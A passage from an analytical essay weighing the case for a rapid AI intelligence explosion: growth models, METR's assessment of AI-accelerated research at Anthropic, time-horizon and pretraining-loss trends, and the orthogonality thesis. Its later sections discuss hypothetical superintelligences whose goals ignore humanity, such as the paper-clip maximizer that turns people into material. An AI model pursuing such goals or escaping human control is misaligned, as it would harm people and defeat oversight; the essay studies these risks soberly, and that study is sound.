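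He begins by arguing that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. This claim requires fast growth to continue while intelligence rises by many orders of magnitude, and fast growth often doesn't continue. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would reach infinity in 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. It is fair to demand extraordinary evidence from anyone who predicts machines as far above us as we are above mice. The demand has less force against someone who predicts a few years of unusually fast progress, which is a much more ordinary event.

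Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased agricultural research spending by over 60% while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. His example closest to AI is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold, and the doublings continued only because companies kept adding people and money. Thorstad says using AI researchers wouldn't help, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who looks for them.

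Thorstad's main example, the semiconductor figure, is no evidence that r is below 1. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times in that period. If the research needed for each doubling rose eighteen-fold over those 21 doublings, each one took only about 14% more research than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 5 in the growth equation. Research productivity fell so far because the technology improved so much. If transistors had been able to do chip research in proportion to their number, progress would have accelerated dramatically. They couldn't, and chips are not software, so this value of r can't be applied to AI.

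Bottlenecks are a more serious difficulty. An algorithm can't run faster than its slowest essential part allows. If programmers can speed up nine-tenths of a computation without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad expects self-improvement to run into such bottlenecks, partly because computer scientists have worked on some algorithms for so long that those algorithms may be close to the best possible. Improving hardware also involves slow steps, such as mining materials, building factories and supplying power.

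He then turns to physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and circuits overheat if too much energy goes through them. These limits matter less to the case in the table, which assumes that nobody makes better chips. Physics would certainly end an explosion at some point, but Thorstad gives no reason to think that point is near the human level.

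His last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources that go into it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvement in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

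Some of this depends on the choice of unit. In chess, every 400 points of Elo rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady gain in Elo is an exponential gain in the odds. But Thorstad's point does reveal a weakness in the growth equation, which assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. If doubling A raised research effort by only 50%, r would have to be above 1.7, instead of above 1, for progress to accelerate. Nobody can work out the true figure from first principles.

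### What Chalmers and Bostrom get wrong

Thorstad also argues that the hypothesis's defenders have not met the burden of proof he sets. The philosopher David Chalmers developed Good's argument for an intelligence explosion in *The Singularity* (2010). Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supports it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says the difference in their design ability was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer while the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

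Thorstad has two good objections. First, Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so his success is no evidence about the thousandth improvement. Second, Chalmers treats greater intelligence as greater design ability, but some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and never designed anything like a computer.

Bostrom gives a more detailed version in *Superintelligence*. He defines the speed of improvement as optimization power, the effort going into improving a system, divided by recalcitrance, the effort needed to raise its intelligence by one more unit. He assumes that a system twice as intelligent supplies twice as much optimization power, and in his illustrative model he also assumes that recalcitrance halves each time intelligence doubles. In that model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand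 times higher after 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months.

Bostrom gives five reasons to expect low recalcitrance, meaning that a system's intelligence would be easy to improve, and Thorstad responds to each. Three are plausible but modest: engineers could quickly improve the first computer emulation of a human brain, feed a system far more text, or run it on better hardware. None of these would necessarily lead to superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that one clever insight might be enough, or that a system might start improving rapidly once its general reasoning passes some threshold. Thorstad says that these two reasons only restate the hope for rapid improvement without supporting it. His criticism is fair, but he is too dismissive about text. He argues that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has made only limited progress with it, but no human being has read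 more than a tiny part of it.

Thorstad's best objection is to Bostrom's use of Moore's law. Bostrom justifies falling recalcitrance by supposing that computers had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. In the growth equation, this means that b is zero and ideas never get harder to find. The eighteen-fold fall in research productivity refutes that assumption, and without it Bostrom's 18-month explosion has no historical support. The range between Bostrom's assumption and Thorstad's conclusion, where b is positive but smaller than k, remains open.

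### A weaker claim that is easier to defend

The philosopher Cameron Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization, have written a reply to critics of the hypothesis (Kirk-Giannini 2025). They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, which needs the kind of growth that Thorstad disputes, from a weak version, which requires only a period of rapid progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. They argue that the weak version is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety.

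The growth equation supports their first point. In the pessimistic case, r = 0.7, if human researchers had been doubling software efficiency once a year and AI took over with an immediate tenfold increase in research effort, the next doubling would take 1.2 months and the one after that 1.6 months, with each slower than the last. The first eight doublings would still take less than three years and make software 256 times as efficient, compared with eight times after three years at the old pace. Progress would not become slower than it was before AI took over until the ninth doubling. So r determines whether progress keeps accelerating, but the size of the initial jump in effort may matter just as much to people living through it.

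The tenfold jump is an assumption, and critics have reason to question it. In Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's model, the number of AI researchers is proportional to the computing power available to run them, adjusted for better software. One critic objected that adding an identical copy of an AI is not like hiring another person, who brings new ideas and different training. Kirk-Giannini replied with the example of Ava, an imaginary researcher at a top laboratory. A company has to hire from a limited pool, so each new engineer will on average be further below Ava's level, but every copy of Ava is as good as the original. Kirk-Giannini added that copies can retrain and come up with new ideas. The critic agreed that the first couple of copies would raise output roughly in proportion, but expected diminishing returns after that, because a company staffed only by Avas would share her blind spots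 and lack the disagreements that science needs. The critic is probably right about very large numbers of copies, since even those with different training would start to have the same ideas.

The two men also defend the strong version, using estimates of r that Ege Erdil and colleagues had made for several kinds of software. Readers found mistakes in how their first draft reported these numbers, and Kirk-Giannini acknowledged two, one of them a misplaced decimal point. The corrected 90% range for that estimate is 0.82 to 2.42, so r could be above or below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson and Daniel Eth, concludes only that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns.

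*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk on the same dispute, treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but says recursive self-improvement could credibly bring changes that matter for safety within a short time. That seems about right, because Thorstad's arguments are strong against growth without limit but weak against a fast rise that later levels off.

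### Can more thinking replace experiments?

The calculations so far treat research effort as one thing, but AI research takes both thought and experiments. A researcher who thinks of a better training method has to train models to find out whether it works. Better software could supply much more thought on the same chips, but most of it would be wasted if progress is limited by the number of chips available for experiments.

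Whitfill and Wu turn this into a precise question. Let K be the computing power available for experiments and L the amount of thinking, by people or machines. They combine the two into research effort with a standard economic formula:

F = (γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight given to computing, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, thinking can replace experiments, and acceleration again requires only that r be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, the formula takes a simpler form and r must be above 1/(1−γ). If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling however much thinking there is. For instance, if σ is 0.5 and a laboratory starts with one unit of each input, weighted equally, even an unlimited supply of researchers would only double its research effort. Lasting acceleration would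 then require b to be negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

To estimate σ, they looked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period when computing became much cheaper compared with salaries. A company that can easily replace staff with computing should respond by buying far more computing per employee, while one that needs both in fixed proportions should barely change the mix. The strength of the response gave an estimate of 2.58, which suggests that thinking can replace experiments quite easily.

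They then tried a second version based on the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, since researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best existing ones. Those models keep growing, and the cost of each such experiment rose faster than salaries. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra thinking without extra experiments would achieve nothing.

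Neither estimate deserves much trust, partly because both come from 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also had no data on how much computing each company used for experiments over time, so they assumed it was always one-third of the computing used for training. The exact fraction doesn't affect the result much, but if it changed over the years, the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

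The disagreement between the two versions could be settled by finding out how well small experiments predict what happens in large models. If an idea that works on a model a thousandth of the size nearly always works on the full one, clever researchers can learn a lot with few chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence against this from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who estimated that better methods cut the computation needed for pretraining by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. If those figures are right, many recent improvements work properly only with enormous amounts of computation. But developers have had more computing power every year, so they have had little reason to look for methods that work without it. AI researchers limited to a fixed number of chips might look for such methods and find them.

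Data could be a bottleneck as well as computing. Cegłowski made an early version of this argument when he used childhood as evidence that intelligent creatures need years of contact with the world. If a model can learn a skill only from real events, such as drug trials, thinking faster won't make those events happen sooner. AI might also help with only some parts of research, and Cunningham and colleagues call the likely result a growth spurt. For instance, if the code that runs calculations on a chip is already 50% efficient, AI can make it at most twice as fast, and then progress depends on whatever AI can't yet improve.

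There is some evidence of this pattern. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, set agents to work on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results leveled off once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing improvements for longer. This is a serious limit on those agents, but it is harder to say whether it would also limit their successors, since more capable agents could find improvements that these agents could not.

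Companies could loosen some of these limits by spending the revenue from more capable AI on chips and data. This feedback loop is slower than the one through software, because factories and power stations take years to build, and it could end if the economy can't support ever larger investments.

### How close the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, published their model in July 2026 and revised it in September. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in human staff or chips. Their answer depends on the product of three quantities.

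The first is r, which, when software and research effort both grow steadily, is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Software efficiency had been roughly tripling every year, and so had the companies' staff and their stock of chips, so Cunningham and colleagues put r at 1, the borderline between speeding up and slowing down. Other published estimates of software progress range from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 10 a year, which would put r between about 0.4 and 2.1.

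The second quantity is how much a model's capabilities rise when its software improves. The Epoch Capabilities Index measures these capabilities by combining results from many tests into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The third quantity is how much each point adds to research effort, which nobody knows. When r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, which works out to roughly 15% per point.

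For comparison, the team looked at Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain comes to only 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger.

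That conclusion is fragile. If r is 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the same survey answers would put Anthropic above it. The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which models became much more useful for research, so the latest points were probably worth more than the early ones. On the other hand, making engineers faster doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because much of the work is waiting for experiments.

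Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who summarized the paper for METR (2026), call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They also list what the companies could publish to narrow the range, such as how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. The most valuable item would be a randomized trial of how much more research people get done with a newer model than with the one before it.

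## What measurements show about AI speeding up AI research

Cegłowski objected in 2016 that the AI people were building looked nothing like the self-improving machine in Bostrom's argument. The systems that worked were fairly simple neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data. He said that progress depended more on collecting data than on new algorithms, and that a trained network was too opaque to tweak, so engineers could improve it only by retraining it on even more data.

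This has held up well as a description of AI. Ten years later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives much the same account in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He writes that most techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a network to predict a very large body of data, a simple process that is hard to interpret.

Cegłowski was wrong to think that progress would have to come from more data. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well but have capability scores of 127 and 149. These scores appear to be on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 is smaller. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

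He also treated retraining as a minor exception, but developers make nearly all their improvements by retraining. AI agents can do a growing share of that work, and by 2026 researchers could start measuring how much difference this makes.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders got their closest look at how much AI speeds up AI research in the fall of 2026, when Anthropic let METR study its research from the inside. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's method. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though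 Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR calls it highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analyzed the data in other ways, and only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR says that gap may exist because Anthropic's older models were better than their scores indicated, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic's models are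 less tuned to tests than its competitors' are.

METR guesses that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80% of it. If so, the additional help from AI made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, since without that help it would have reached only about 1.2 times its old pace. With the same 80% share, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speed-up gives factors from 1.2 to 2.1. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but thinks that factors besides AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

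Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. This gap is serious because researchers need to know about bottlenecks to predict from the growth models whether progress will keep accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that one of METR's central conclusions was that it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but complains that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

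There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgment. It publicly criticized the redactions while acknowledging that it could lose access to companies as a result. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. However, one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict had to review the work.

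In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says the report's private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

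### Did AI cause the speed-up?

The claim that AI caused the faster progress is the weakest part of the public case, because a change in training methods could explain the same scores. In 2024 developers began to release reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the following two years as over the two years before, and it dates the acceleration to April 2024. More frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, but Epoch AI's main conclusions held when it prepared the data in ways that avoid this problem.

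In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 speed-up was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025, when their pace also increased by a factor of about two. If coding agents had doubled the pace of an industry that had already doubled its pace once, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as they did before 2024, but they aren't. Each company sped up only once, so METR may simply have measured Anthropic catching up on large-scale reasoning training.

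This explains the public scores at least as well as METR's account does, and it fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together. Both explanations could be partly true. The main reason to favor METR's account is that its staff saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not. Choosing between the two therefore means deciding how far to trust METR's reading of evidence that Anthropic won't publish.

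Figures for individual researchers are also inconclusive. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), Thomas Kwa of METR infers from this that coding agents alone more than double what each researcher gets done. The inference works only if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Faster researchers also still have to wait for their experiments.

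### How long a task AI can finish

METR also measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. Skilled people first do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve of this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, p is the model's chance of completing it, and β measures how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. If β is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon completes 3-hour tasks 80% of the time and 48-hour tasks 20% of the time. These hours are how long a skilled person would take, and the model may work much faster or slower.

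*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. By March, Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, for example from 12 hours to 120 hours, which is three weeks of full-time work.

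METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than its estimates for individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. METR also has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long a person would need for them. Its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

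Doublings of the time horizon also don't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizons of 2026 models are well past 30 minutes, so recent doublings probably represent more progress than some earlier ones.

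Time horizons show fast progress but no sudden change in pace in 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the doubling time in the earlier version of METR's chart was four months, only slightly longer than in the new version.

### Tasks that need judgment

Most of METR's original tasks have answers that a computer can check. That suits current models, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can score each attempt immediately. Much of research can't be scored this way. For example, it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice, and even then people may disagree.

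METR's November update therefore included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Press accounts differ on how useful the designs were. According to MIT Technology Review, whose article Newsroom America summarizes, METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that researchers need to do much more work to understand why.

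Even in software, automatic checks can miss problems that an expert would notice. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined code changes that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test based on real programs. The people who maintain those programs would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic checks. This is also a reason to be careful when interpreting Anthropic's eightfold increase in code.

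AI with weak judgment can still speed up research, but only up to a point. It can write the code and run the experiments while people decide what is worth trying and what the results mean. Research would go faster until people could no longer keep up with the decisions. After that, faster AI would help only if it also made better decisions. Any further speed-up therefore depends largely on how much training on tasks with checkable answers improves judgment elsewhere. Training on one kind of task has brought some improvement on others in the past, but METR's results suggest that it isn't enough yet.

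### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, its record of pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Someone gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability that it assigned to "chocolate". The loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, comes from doing this for every word fragment in a text:

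L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(i)

Here p(i) is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next, and N is the number of fragments. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one in four has a loss of about 1.39. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, but no model can reach that on real text, because some of what people write is unpredictable.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the probability that a model gave to the correct next fragment of code rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year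 after it. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, would predict a slowdown.

The exact ratio isn't very informative. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR gets anything from 4 to 10, depending on how it fits the trend. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the sample of code is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into fragments. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later fall look more sudden if OpenAI didn't correct for it. Training on more code can also make a model better at predicting code without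 improving it as much at other things.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers a more ordinary explanation for the fall itself. gw says that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, described Spud, the company's model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then used computing power that it couldn't use well before. GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud, which is enough time for another large training run.

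By a rough calculation, delayed research could account for most of the sevenfold figure. On METR's fitted lines, the loss fell by about 0.07 in the three years or so before the break and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it. If OpenAI had made the same progress evenly over the whole period, the loss would have fallen by about 0.05 a year, only about twice the earlier rate. However, AI may also have helped OpenAI solve the problems that caused the delay. If gw is right, the curve should flatten when OpenAI runs out of delayed improvements.

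Anthropic's data give gw's explanation some support. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different texts, so nobody can compare their numbers directly. But OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and Anthropic hadn't, so one would expect a sharper break at OpenAI if delay caused much of the difference.

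### Why test scores show no matching break

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026, though one should appear if OpenAI's models suddenly began to improve seven times as fast. METR suggested a reason on December 5, in a preliminary note by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich that Techkoll describes. Models differ in how well they use additional output, such as a long chain of reasoning, and the tests behind both indexes let them write as much as is useful. A model can therefore score higher by making better use of long reasoning, even if its loss hardly changes.

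OpenAI's history fits this suggestion. Its models' loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, over almost three years, while reasoning made them far more capable. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Capabilities could have grown at a fairly steady pace throughout, with most of the gains coming first from reasoning and later from pretraining. Kaplan likewise says that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved the test scores of Anthropic's models but hardly changed their loss.

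METR presents this only as a possible explanation, but it is a good reason not to read the sevenfold figure as a sevenfold speed-up in AI progress. Test scores could also hide part of a real acceleration, because the best models now get nearly everything right on many tests.

### Faster research, feedback and forecasts

AI almost certainly speeds up AI research. METR's estimates, Anthropic's internal figures and the growing length of the tasks that agents can finish all support this, and even critics such as nostalgebraist mainly dispute how much of the recent change AI caused. The size of the effect is much less certain. METR's published work is consistent with a speedup factor between 1.2 and about 2 at Anthropic.

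It is harder to show that the speed-up compounds. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research once and has no further effect. Three years would bring six years of progress at the old pace. Now suppose each year's better models raise the pace by 50%, so that research goes at 2, 3 and then 4.5 times the old pace. Three years would bring nine and a half years of progress. The two cases are identical in the first year, and there is only about one year of data since Anthropic's pace changed. If the speed-up compounds, the line of test scores should keep getting steeper. So far, nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line after a single break, though the points are few and noisy.

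Nobody can tell from these trends whether the speed-up will continue. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. In February 2026, Kwa published a forecast from a simple model in which AI research is 99% automated by around 2032. Kwa's forecast is older and uses a stricter standard, which may explain part of the difference. The rest depends largely on judgment and experiments, and past scores are a poor guide to those.

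The companies could also decide to slow down. Pachocki proposes that they agree on limits for pretraining loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures but warns against relying on loss alone. Lorica explains one difficulty, which is that companies that could no longer lower their loss would have more reason to improve their models through reinforcement learning. That method brought much of the progress from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss.

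## Does great intelligence bring humane goals?

The third step of the argument for danger is that a superintelligence's goals need not be human goals. The argument needs this step because a machine that does better research than any laboratory is dangerous only if it uses that ability for something people would object to. A natural objection is that a mind that understands nearly everything ought to understand that people matter.

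The usual illustration is the paper-clip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only final goal (something it pursues for its own sake) is to make as many paper clips as possible. The AI becomes superintelligent and turns the whole world into paper clips. It has no hostility toward people, but it uses them as material too because their blood contains iron.

Cegłowski doesn't believe in the paper-clip maximizer, a machine that could supposedly have a rewarding conversation with you about Shakespeare and would still turn your body into paper clips. He thinks that complex minds are likely to have complex motivations, and that this may be part of what it means to be intelligent. A real paper-clip maximizer, he says, would probably spend its time writing poems about paper clips or arguing about them on Reddit. He also cites a robot in the cartoon *Rick and Morty* that despairs when its maker tells it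 that its purpose is to pass the butter.

In MIRI's reply, Graves agrees that high intelligence probably requires a complex understanding of the world, but he sees no reason why the goals it serves must be complex too. A corporation, for example, may try to maximize its net present value, roughly what all its future profits are worth today. That is a single number, but pursuing it takes complex organization and planning. An AI could likewise compare writing poetry with building a factory by estimating how many paper clips each would produce. It could understand a brilliant argument for poetry and still build the factory, because the argument would not change the number of paper clips.

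The corporation shows that a simple goal can organize complicated work. It is weaker evidence about a single mind, because employees have their own motives and some will refuse to do something monstrous for profit. A chess program plays brilliantly with winning as its only aim, but it can only play chess. Neither example is a broad mind with one simple goal. People are the obvious examples of broad minds, and they all have many motives, so Cegłowski's guess is reasonable, although it relies on a single species.

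Even if he is right, complex motives need not be kind. An AI might love elegant proofs, symmetrical buildings and difficult puzzles, get bored easily, and keep changing its mind about which it likes best. Such an AI is much easier to believe in than the paper-clip maximizer, but it is no safer if it doesn't care about people. Complexity might help a little, since a mind with many motives is more likely to include some concern for people, and even weak concern might be enough if the AI had to give up very little to spare us.

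### Possible, easy to build, or likely?

Cegłowski is attacking a view from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). This view, the orthogonality thesis, is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Orthogonal means at right angles, and Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

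People use the thesis to support three different claims about a superintelligence whose goals leave no room for humanity:

- Such a mind is possible.
- Such a mind is at least as easy to build as one with humane goals.
- Such a mind is what developers are likely to build.

Bostrom's thesis is only that such a mind is possible. He adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence any particular goal might not be easy in practice. He also believes that simple goals would be easier to build in than human values, but that is a separate claim about engineering. It is plausible if programmers have to write the goal in code, since nobody knows how to write down everything that people value. It is less obviously true of systems that learn from human writing.

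The pseudonymous writer Arepo complains in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* that people defend a claim about what is possible and then talk as if they had shown that intelligence and goals are unrelated. In one of Arepo's polls, 14 of 16 people said the orthogonality thesis implies no relationship between the two, or an extremely weak one. In another poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible in theory. The polls are tiny, and Arepo admits that their wording may have confused people. Confusing the two claims mattered because, as Arepo recalls in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (2026), the thesis then seemed to be one of the main reasons people predicted doom.

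*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) reconstructs the argument that superintelligence is dangerous from two premises: superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. These premises show that nobody can rule out a disaster, but they don't show that one is probable. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out a version that replaces the second premise with a stronger one. It claims that a goal-directed superhuman system would probably want a future about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe, and this claim needs its own evidence.

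Some people argue that few of the enormous number of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so a mind with a randomly chosen goal would almost certainly be dangerous. But developers don't choose goals at random. Most ways of putting a car's parts together produce something that won't drive, yet nearly every car that leaves a factory drives. The danger depends on how accurately developers can give an AI the goals they intend, which we can't learn by counting possible goals. Arepo points out that the overwhelming majority of software engineers don't want to wipe out the world, and that this could outweigh a lot of technical difficulty. However, a bad goal might be much harder to notice than a car that won't start.

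Arepo also suggests ways intelligence and humane motives might be connected in practice. Copying a human brain might be the easiest way to build a powerful AI, and the copy could inherit human motives, though Bostrom warns that they might not survive the copying or later enhancement. It might also be impossible to predict social behavior well without some real sense of social responsibility. Arepo doesn't think psychopaths refute this, since no known human lacks moral instincts entirely. But psychopaths show that someone can manipulate people skillfully while caring very little about them.

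### Pinker's objection

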